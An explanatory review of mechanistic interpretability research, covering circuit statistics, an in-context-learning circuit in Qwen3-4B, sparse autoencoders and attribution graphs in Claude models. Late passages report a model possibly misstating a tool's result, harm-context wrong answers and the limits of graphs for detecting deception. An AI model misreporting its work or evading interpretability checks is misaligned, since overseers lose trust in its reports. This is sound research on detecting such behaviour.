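An ordinary 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size, fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every hundred prompts gets many chances to be misled. An anytime-valid interval has at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true value, however often the researcher looks. The simplest version divides the permitted error δ, here 0.05, among all possible sample sizes, giving each sample size n a share of

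δₙ = 6δ ÷ (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. The interval after n tests is then

average so far ± √(ln(2/δₙ) ÷ (2n))

This protection widens the margin. A sample of 738 is enough for a margin of five percentage points if the size is fixed in advance, but here it gives a margin of almost 11 points.

A second version is much tighter when the scores vary little. Imagine a gambler who bets against a proposed value m for the true average, starting with a capital of 1. After n tests the capital is the product of the terms

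1 + λₜ(Yₜ − m)

where λₜ is the size of the bet on test t, chosen from earlier results only. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every m for which it does reach 20.

Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, with up to 2,000 tests each:

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Tests to confirm at least 90%, simple version | Tests to confirm at least 90%, betting version | Tests to confirm at least 95%, betting version |
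|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% | More than 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 95.9% | More than 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 97.2% | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

At 2,000 tests, the simple version had a margin of about 7 percentage points and the betting version about half a point. Restoring just the three name movers recovered almost as much as restoring 13 heads, even though ablating those three does little harm. An OR-like combination produces this pattern. The averages don't show any overshoot, because a patch that makes the model far more confident than it originally was counts only as a full recovery.

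The method also lets a researcher scan many components and report the best one, but this requires a stricter threshold. For all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the simplest correction divides the 5% by 144. A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, giving those results less weight so that the average still describes the original population. In Asiaee's experiments on a small image classifier, this focused sampling typically needed more tests than plain random sampling, both to confirm a high score and to rule one out.

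Asiaee says that the method solves a problem of estimation, not identification. It can show how precisely a researcher has measured a score, but not whether the score reflects the mechanism the model uses. For example, more tests would narrow the margin of error around the 46.7% effect that Makelov and colleagues measured in GPT-2's MLP, but would not show whether the model normally uses that pathway.

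## How much does a thoroughly tested circuit leave unexplained?

Researchers often found the problems described above years after a circuit was published. In their November 2026 study of in-context learning, Gao and Gao guarded against several of them from the start. They used random-head controls and fresh prompts, compared closely matched prompts, and wrote down some predictions in advance. They also published unfavorable results, which makes it possible to estimate how much their circuit leaves out.

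The behaviour is narrow. A model sees up to twelve short sentences, each followed by one of two labels, and must label a new sentence. The study covered three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, and analysed Qwen3-4B in most detail. That model has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, 1,152 in total.

### The algorithm on one prompt

Suppose the model reads these lines:

- The pasta was cold → bar
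- We loved the little beach → foo
- The hotel lost our bags → bar
- Everyone danced until midnight → foo
- The film dragged on for hours →

The right answer is "bar", the label that follows the other complaints. The model can't have learned this meaning of "bar" in training, so it has to get it from the prompt. According to Gao and Gao, Qwen3-4B does so by building a small lookup table:

1. Each label token becomes a slot in the table. The residual stream there already identifies the label. About twenty heads in the middle layers, the writers, attend from the label back to its sentence and add the sentence's class, such as "complaint".
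2. At the final arrow, the model works out the class of the new sentence. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, do much of this.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, the readers, attend to the slots whose class matches and copy their labels. They work like induction heads, except that they match the class of a sentence and not an exact token.
4. Heads in the last six layers, the copiers, help turn the result into logits.

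Two more groups of heads control the lookup. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a reader with nothing to look up still has to attend to something, and in these models it attends mostly to the first token of the prompt. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect that a label has occurred twice, a sign that the prompt contains a pattern. Their signal feeds the gate, a direction in the residual stream that moves the readers' attention from the first token to the slots.

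The other group, the brakes, is about two dozen heads that lower the score of the most recent label, here "foo". Without them, the model tends to repeat the last label, because the readers are biased toward recent slots.

### How the links were tested

Gao and Gao define the margin as the difference in log-probability between the right and wrong labels. On their main test prompts, Qwen3-4B had an average margin of 0.55 with labels like "foo" and "bar", and 1.14 with rarer invented words like "quil" and "zorp". At these margins, the right label was about 1.7 and 3.1 times as likely as the wrong one, respectively, so the behaviour itself is fairly weak.

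Most of the tests used twin prompts, which are identical token for token except in one place. The researchers patched activations from one twin into the other to see which ones carried the difference:

| Difference between the twins | Change in margin | What carried it |
|---|---|---|
| Labels swapped throughout | −7.18 | Values at the label tokens in layers 21–29 (86%) |
| One example sentence replaced with one of the other class | −2.87 | Label tokens in layers 21–29 (82%), through the keys |
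| One example sentence replaced with another of the same class | +0.08 | Nothing above 0.06 |
| New sentence replaced with one of the other class | −1.33 | Two heads (40%); random pairs carried under 4% |

The first two rows support the idea that the readers find a slot by its key, which holds the class of the sentence, and copy its value, which holds the label. The third row shows that the class matters, not the particular sentence.

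Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the whole effect of swapping the labels. This proves nothing about the circuit, because the two prompts differ only at those tokens, so the same would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. A reviewer pointed this out, and the two researchers now rely on patches to a limited range of layers.

Among the other links, the evidence is weakest for the individual writers, none of which carried more than 5% of the effect. It is stronger for the top twenty writers together, which carried 64% to 92%.

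Replacing the outputs of twenty readers with their outputs on a twin input with the classes flipped produced about 60% of the change in the margin. The researchers then blocked some of the routes from the readers to the answer. Only a quarter to a third of the readers' effect went through the late attention heads, which include the copiers. Another 30% to 40% went through the late MLPs, and the rest went directly to the logits.

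More of the gate remains unexplained. Ablating the sixteen repeat detectors removed only about half of the difference in the gate signal between prompts with and without repeated labels, and Gao and Gao say they don't know where the other half comes from. In a later experiment, ablating the same heads lowered the signal much less, from 18 to 13 instead of to about 0, and they don't explain the discrepancy. When they added the gate signal by hand, a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer passed through the twenty readers they tested, and they could not identify the routes for the rest.

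### How much of the answer the named heads keep

To test the whole circuit, the pair kept the named heads at the final arrow and replaced the output of every other head there. The first version had 67 heads and missed a lot, since removing the unnamed heads in layers 20 to 27 alone reduced the margin by about 60%.

They then ablated the heads in those layers one at a time and found eight more that mattered. Adding four from earlier layers brought the total to 79. In experiments with meaningful labels such as "animal" and "food", these 79 heads kept only about a quarter of the part of the margin that depends on the examples rather than on the meaning of the labels. Those experiments added another 110 heads, so the final circuit has 189, or 16% of the model's total.

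The paper reports how far the margin rises or falls, which gives the share that each version keeps:

share kept = (full model's margin + change) ÷ full model's margin

With 79 heads and labels like "foo", for example, the margin fell by 0.28, so the share is (0.55 − 0.28) ÷ 0.55, or 49%.

| Heads kept at the final arrow | Reference value | Labels like "foo" | Labels like "quil" |
|---|---|---|---|
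| 79 named heads | Another prompt | 49% | 59% |
| 79 named heads | Mean | 60% | 77% |
| 189 named heads | Another prompt | 262% | 211% |
| 189 named heads | Mean | 269% | 242% |
| About 79 random heads | Another prompt | −18% | 14% |
| No heads | Another prompt | −25% | 17% |

Gao and Gao summarise the results for 79 heads as "about 60%", which is slightly too high for one type of label and slightly too low for the other. The named heads do far better than random ones, so the circuit clearly contains much of what matters. But some of what it leaves out may have no compact description. Of the 640 heads in layers 0 to 19, all but four changed the margin by less than 0.02 when ablated alone, yet removing all the unnamed heads in those layers reduced the margin by 25% to 29%.

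The 189-head circuit has the opposite problem, with a margin more than twice the full model's. The pair consider the circuit complete in the layers where the lookup takes place, because removing the other heads there doesn't lower the margin. Removing them raises it, though, so many of those heads normally work against the answer. By the definition of completeness used for the Mary-and-John circuit, they belong in the circuit too.

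Under the "another prompt" reference, the 189-head circuit has a margin that differs from the full model's by 0.89 and 1.26 for the two types of label. With no heads at all, the gaps are smaller, at 0.69 and 0.95, though in the opposite direction. The 189 heads are enough to produce the right answer, but they don't accurately reproduce Qwen3-4B's confidence in it.

### What the test leaves out

The shares depend heavily on the reference value. In the clearest case, mentioned earlier, the named heads did no better than random ones (−0.79 and −0.88, against −0.83 and −0.79) when the reference values were averages over ordinary text. These averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' normal outputs as averages over similar prompts were. The researchers think that replacing about a thousand heads with such unusual values disrupts the later layers too badly for the test to distinguish good circuits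 from bad ones. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the result holds only for reference values close to normal.

Even a closely matched reference can give misleading results. In an early version of the test, the replacement values came from the next prompt in the dataset, which contained the same sentences with a different pair of labels. That prompt had the same answer pattern, so its values helped the circuit. The circuit's 79 heads appeared to beat the full model by 0.49 with labels like "foo". After this mistake was corrected, the circuit fell 0.28 short of the full model.

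The test also covers only the heads at the final arrow. At every other position, all the heads run normally, including those that fill the slots, and the MLPs run normally at every position. The percentages therefore measure how well the named heads read the table, but not whether the named writers are enough to build it. The evidence for the building step comes from the twin prompts.

The circuit also doesn't explain how the model recognises that "The film dragged on for hours" is a complaint. Gao and Gao treat that recognition as an input to the circuit, though it is arguably the harder part of the task and the lookup depends on it. When the classes depended on something the model doesn't represent in a simple form, such as whether a word has an even number of letters, the model never learned the labels from examples. Writing the class into the slots and the final arrow by hand raised accuracy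 from 50% to 71%.

The pair did not properly test whether the circuit is minimal either. No single head is necessary, and the largest loss from ablating one was 0.14. A head might still matter once its backups are gone. The test for the Mary-and-John circuit checks for this, but the pair did not run it, so some of the 189 heads may be redundant.

The researchers explain the large number of heads partly by each head's limited strength. No head adds more than 0.2 to the margin directly, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven. If this were the whole explanation, a few stronger heads could replace many weak ones. But when the researchers ablated seventeen of the twenty readers and quadrupled the output of the other three, they recovered about half of the lost margin with rare-word labels and only about an eighth with labels like "foo".

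### The predictions that failed

The most informative failure concerns a formula for how much attention a reader pays to the matching slots. If N is the number of slots and n the number that match, then

attention on matching slots = n·e^L ÷ (n·e^L + N − n + r)

Here L measures how strongly the head's attention favors a match, and r is the combined weight of everything that isn't a slot, including the first token. Each head has its own L and r. On prompts with twelve examples, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B. It also worked fairly well on prompts with only one example per class, which the researchers had not used to fit it.

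The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples. For an invented head with e^L = 3 and r = 12, it predicts that attention to matching slots rises from 50% (18 ÷ 36) with six matching slots out of twelve to 56% (27 ÷ 48) with nine out of eighteen. In real heads, this attention hardly increased. One head put 18% of its attention on six matching slots and 19% on nine. The median error was 0.15, against the pair's target of less than 0.07, and the formula overestimated the attention of more than nine in ten heads. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching slots, for reasons that are still unknown.

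Other predictions failed too:

- Ablating the seven heads with the largest direct effects should have removed 0.3 to 0.5 of a margin of 0.68. It removed 0.16, and the interval included zero.
- Further training on prompts with many examples should have strengthened the brakes. It left them unchanged and made the readers about three times as important.
- A search for missing heads in the last eight layers should have found ten at most. It found 37.

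The last of these is the most relevant to completeness, because the researchers had already searched those layers using labels like "foo" and thought they had found everything. The heads they missed mattered only when the labels were real words.

### What differed between models

Gao and Gao count a link as replicated if the same experiment changes the margin in the same direction in another model, even if the size of the effect differs by up to a factor of three. By this standard, most of the algorithm appears in all three models. The details vary much more:

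| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the final circuit | 189 of 1,152 | 122 of 576 | 163 of 672 |
| Share of a class flip carried by twenty readers | 60% | 105% | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect that passes through the last layers | 64% | 63% | None |
| Heads that identify the new sentence's class | Two do 40% of the work | Many | Many |

The second and third rows are for labels like "quil". The gate is also much weaker in Llama. When no label in the prompt repeats, Qwen3-4B answers with one of the labels on 10% of prompts, compared with 67% for Llama. Tests clearly supported the link from the repeat detectors to the answer only in Qwen3-4B.

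Heads can keep their roles when developers train a model further. The pair tested the same 189 heads, without a new search, in the chat version of Qwen3-4B, which comes from the base model they studied. With meaningful labels, the heads kept 79% of the part of the margin that depends on the examples.

### From one behaviour to a whole model

All of this work explains how three models choose between two labels. Extending such explanations to everything a model does would be difficult even if each circuit were complete, partly because researchers have chosen behaviours that suit their methods. Gao and Gao needed short answers they could score as right or wrong and prompts they could match token by token, and open-ended writing provides neither.

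In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) call the study of conveniently chosen behaviours "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. They argue that the published successes make an arbitrary behaviour seem easier to explain than it is, and note that attempts to explain less convenient behaviours have gone worse. They also question starting from tasks that people have defined, since a model may not divide up its work in the same way.

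Explaining a whole model would be easier if its circuits shared parts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the pessimistic case, in which a model handles every task in its own way and a circuit for each task would be no easier to understand than the model itself. They tested whether circuits share parts in GPT-2 medium by comparing the Mary-and-John task with a question about colours. A colour prompt might list a red cup, a green book and a brown bag, then ask for the colour of the book.

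Both tasks require the model to pick one item from a list and copy it. Of the 32 heads that were important for at least one task, 25 were important for both. The main difference was how the model chose the item. In the Mary-and-John task, the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the wrong name. In the colour task, a different group of heads steers the name movers towards the right colour, and the S-inhibition heads are active but don't help.

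GPT-2 medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. If the two circuits share a mechanism, the S-inhibition heads should help here too. Merullo and colleagues forced three of them, along with a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the Mary-and-John circuit. This shows that the connection between the S-inhibition heads and the mover heads works in both tasks, although the model itself didn't become better at the colour task, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong.

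Not all circuits overlap. Merullo and colleagues found that the greater-than circuit shared essentially nothing with the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews this and later work and warns against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Reuse also makes each head harder to describe, because a description based on one task may be too narrow. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small turned out to suppress repeated words in general, not just in the task where it was first described.

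### Why small remainders matter

If researchers could explain 98% of what a model does, the importance of the remaining 2% would depend on how they measured it, as work on sparse autoencoders shows. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a model's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers can replace the activations with this approximation and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

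At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with GPT-4, using 16 million features at a single layer. On a common measure, the approximation scored 98.2%. This measure compares the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text, with the loss when the layer's activations are all zero:

score = (loss with zeros − loss with the approximation) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

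Setting a whole layer of the residual stream to zero ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor approximation looks good by comparison. In an invented example where the normal loss is 2 and the loss with zeros is 12, an approximation with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2%.

Gao and colleagues therefore estimated that training a model to the same loss as GPT-4 running on the approximation would take only 10% of the computation GPT-4 had needed. The two figures can differ so much because loss falls slowly as training continues, so a small difference in loss can represent a large amount of training. The 10% does not mean that the model lost 90% of its abilities.

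That result is now two years old and concerns one layer of one model. A newer figure covers nearly all of a much smaller model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active parts, leaving out the matrices that convert between tokens and vectors. Their method also estimates which parts the model needs for each token, 205 on average. They measured the loss with different parts switched on:

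| Parts switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above one half | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute. The lower rows matter more for interpretability, because an explanation of a particular prediction would use only the parts needed for that prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think their results compare well with the 10% for GPT-4, since they replaced nearly the whole model rather than one layer. But they caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained with similar efficiency, and that few other researchers report this measure.

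More recent tests of sparse autoencoders usually report only the increase in loss. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), replacing activations in nine open models with an autoencoder's approximation raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24. Handling the largest direction of variation separately reduced the increase by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by at most 11% in the other models. These increases can't be converted into lost compute without knowing how each model's loss fell during training.

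Some of the unexplained part is predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a simple linear formula can predict about half of an autoencoder's error from the original activations, and over 90% of the variation in the error's size. Larger autoencoders also mostly make large errors on the same passages as smaller ones. An explanation built on autoencoder features could therefore look good on average and still fail repeatedly on the same kinds of text.

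## Can circuits be traced in the large models that companies deploy?

Most of the circuits described so far come from models that were small or old when researchers studied them. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for tracing circuits in a model it was selling at the time, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another while the model answers a single prompt. Researchers have used these graphs to work out parts of how the model reaches some of its answers, but they got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

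### Replacing the MLPs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) begin by training a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the transcoder's features are easier to interpret. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation.

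Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For layer ℓ:

features at ℓ = JumpReLU(encoder at ℓ × residual stream at ℓ)

predicted MLP output at ℓ = sum of the contributions from features at layers 1 to ℓ

JumpReLU sets a feature to zero if its input is below a threshold. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs and penalizes using many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

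Replacing the MLPs with the features gives a rough copy of the original model, called a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the copy and the original made the same top prediction on 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

### From the replacement model to a graph

A copy that agrees half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt they study. The whole procedure has six steps:

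1. Run the original model on the prompt and record how far each MLP's output differs from the transcoder's prediction. Add the difference back as an error term.
2. Fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values on this prompt.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on every later feature and on the logits.
4. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the answer.
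5. Group features that play similar roles, such as three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts.
6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether the results match the graph.

After the first two steps, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

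The second step makes the third one simple. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, fixing these values removes the non-linear parts of attention and rescaling. The connections between features are then linear:

effect of feature s on feature t = activation of s × weight from s to t

input to t = sum of all the effects on t

The weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature, including routes through attention heads. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of a "Texas" feature. If other features add 1 and an error term adds 0.5, the total is 3.5, and the graph shows how much each source contributed. The graph can't explain the error term itself, because nothing in the graph leads into it.

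Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. To prune it, the researchers scale the effects on each node so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled effects, A² gives the influence along two-step paths, A³ along three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the answer typically removes about nine in ten of them and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%. What remains can still have hundreds of nodes. The researchers group these by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

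### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which also traced addition in this model, found evidence of two mechanisms behind this answer. In one, the model identifies the state as Texas and then retrieves the capital of Texas. The other uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

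In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Those features and the "Texas" features both feed into "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features, skipping the Texas step.

The team then tested the two-step path by changing groups of features in the original model. To inhibit a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their usual values, a stronger change than ablation. For the last test in the table, they took "California" features from a version of the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

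| Change to Claude 3.5 Haiku | Result |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" features weaken and "say a capital" features barely change. The model names other state capitals. |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" features weaken, and "Texas" features barely change. |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives answers that aren't capitals. |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento". |

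The last result is the most convincing because, as in an interchange intervention, the explanation predicts one specific new answer and the model gives it. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention. These tests show that the Texas step can determine the answer, but not how much the model normally relies on that step and how much on the shortcut.

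Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold the changed features' effects fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer have to respond as the graph's direct connections predict. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. They also settled the labels and groups before measuring anything, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

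### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues call the figure of a quarter a rough estimate. Their published examples are all successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, an experienced researcher can spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. Validation takes longer, and someone has to train the transcoder before any of this work can start.

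Error terms are one reason that tracing fails. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder's predictions had a normalised error of 21.7%. Error terms matter most on unusual text. When Ameisen and colleagues asked the model for malware, writing the request in scrambled letters and capitals, it refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. They could see features related to refusal at the start of the reply but could not trace what had activated them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that removing error terms from the residual stream severely disrupts a model, so the interpretable part of a circuit depends on error terms that researchers can't interpret.

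The features may also reproduce an MLP's output through different steps from those the model uses. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary single-layer transcoders shows a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses the chain into features at the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the original model contains this loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

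Ameisen and colleagues tested for such differences by ablating features in the original model. The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the corrected copy and the original. One layer later, the responses were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The responses differed more over the following layers, especially in size. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains.

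Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model confidently makes something up, a researcher has to find out why a "can't answer" feature was inactive, and millions of other features are inactive too. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" revealed the relevant features, but this method requires some idea of which prompts to compare.

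Each graph also describes only one prompt. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. The same mechanism may therefore look different from one graph to the next. In principle, the transcoder's weights describe how features interact on any prompt, but many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret the general connections for addition, where they could restrict the analysis to features that are active on sums, but they found most other connections hard to understand.

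For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method to show that a model is safe. They would treat finding no sign of deception as only weak evidence, because the method could easily have missed the relevant computation.

### A test on a known circuit

Outside groups can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights, but they can apply the method to open models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, which is a good test because the known circuit relies heavily on MLPs. The team trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features. The replacement model reached 59% token accuracy, which the team considered consistent with Anthropic's results.

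Researchers made a graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", picked out its most influential features, and tested how those features responded to about a hundred other start years. Many of the features clearly involved comparing numbers. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" responds to later years in passages full of dates, including a date in Roman numerals.

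But the features did not behave like the neurons that Hanna and colleagues had found, which favour different endings depending on the start year. The top feature in the graph promotes large numbers whatever the start year, so it can support "62" even when the start year is 1790. Another feature depends on the start year, but it affects the answer only for years from about 1706 to 1714. Presumably other features do the same job for other years, but they can't appear in a graph for 1711.

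Goodfire concluded that the method finds real and interpretable structure without much guidance, though it may divide up the computation differently than the model does. The comparison is inexact because Hanna and colleagues chose their neurons using many prompts.

### Adding attention

The largest gap in the original method is attention. The method holds attention patterns fixed, so its graphs can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with a second "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it leaves out the induction step, which Elhage and colleagues had already explained in a two-layer model.

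The same happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter "B" but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct.

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs. A head's attention score for an earlier position, before the softmax, is the product of a query and a key. Both are linear functions of the residual stream, which is approximately a sum of features. The score therefore splits into a sum over pairs:

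score ≈ sum over all pairs of (strength of query feature × strength of key feature × weight of the pair)

A positive weight means that the two features together increase the head's attention to the earlier position, and a negative weight means they reduce it. For multiple-choice questions, the key feature marks a correct answer and the query feature marks the point where the model must choose an option. Some heads have a strong positive weight for this pair, which explains how they find the right option. Lieberum and colleagues had found heads with a similar role in Chinchilla.

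The drawback is the number of feature pairs. If 200 features are active at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs for every position it could attend to. The pattern may also be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone.

Another approach is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to make each head attend to fewer positions. Across ten attribution graphs, 90% of the total attribution came from 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in the ordinary model. These simpler graphs describe the retrained model, so they would help explain a deployed model only if its developer had trained it this way.

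### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to harmful questions

Attention turned out to be central to a stranger behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers a simple two-choice question correctly. If the user first says something that suggests they will use the answer to do harm, the model often picks the wrong option instead of refusing. A study by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), published that November, traced the cause with 129 such questions:

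| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 100% |
| With a statement of harmful intent | 48.1% |
| With the statement, one refusal feature suppressed | 93% |
| With the statement, a harm feature strengthened on the wrong option | 81% |

The team considered three explanations. The first was that the harmful context changes which answer the model represents as correct, but in 93% of cases the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The second was that the heads select the right option and a later layer reverses the choice, but the heads that normally attend to the right option no longer did so reliably.

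The third was that something interferes with those heads. The team found a feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active in ordinary text when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. As a query feature, it combines with features for harmful phrases to reduce attention to those phrases. The weight for this pair was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for a thousand random pairs. Suppressing the feature restored accuracy to 93%, and suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads worked equally well.

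This is good evidence that the feature causes most of the wrong answers on these questions, and that it acts through attention. The evidence doesn't show that the model deliberately picks the wrong option. A model that reliably did so would score close to 0%, whereas 48.1% is about what guessing would give. That score fits the team's description of attention patterns becoming muddled, so that the right and wrong options received similar attention.

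The other half of the mechanism is less clear. If harm features on the correct option reduce attention to it, suppressing the one the team had identified should help, but it didn't consistently. Strengthening that feature on the wrong option did help (last row of the table). The team suggests that many features across many layers may represent harm, and adds that error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways they don't yet understand.

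The 93% also comes from the set of questions in which the team noticed the feature, so it may not hold for other questions. The base model, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant, answered all 129 correctly even with the harmful statements, so the later training must have produced the behaviour. The team doesn't know whether that training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting. They have seen similar interactions when users ask for a diagnosis or for help with fraud, but haven't studied those cases as closely.

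### Graphs for newer models

Anthropic has since used attribution graphs to investigate odd behaviour in models before release. Its *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two cases. In the first, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Some features related to deception were active, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model was lying.

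The graph showed two competing paths. One led from the tool's result to a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, which was stronger, led from a feature for numbers ending in 91 that had become active while the model was reading the question, before it used the tool. Anthropic concluded that the model had repeated its own earlier answer and had not set out to deceive. But features for deception and mistakes became active after it wrote "491", which suggests that the model then represented its statement as false. The graph explains one number in the reply, and whether the model was deceptive depends partly on what came after that number.

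In the second case, which came from training, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. The training data had wrongly rewarded 48 as the answer. The graph traced the "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer.

Both explanations are plausible, but the system card, unlike the Dallas study, reports no experiment that changed the features in question. The supporting evidence in the triangle case comes from an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its description included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

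Outside Anthropic, researchers have used the method mainly on open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free software library for making the graphs. Several groups have built their own versions, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that processes both images and text, though human experts still had to derive the final circuits from the graphs.

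Some researchers now question whether transcoders are needed. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave much better results than the model's own neurons. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) measured how much of the influence on an answer each approach captured with 10 to 100 active units. One published set of transcoders, Gemma Scope, did better than neurons, but another common type did not. Neurons also avoid the error term that transcoders introduce, because the full set of neurons reproduces the MLP exactly.

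The same paper used neurons to trace expressions of distress in Gemma 3 27B, a much larger open model. The researchers had Claude Haiku keep only the candidate neurons that clearly related to distress or apology. The graph shows that these neurons take part in the behaviour, but it can't show how much of the behaviour they account for, because the filter removed every neuron that was off-topic or hard to interpret.

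## How much of the labour have machines taken over?

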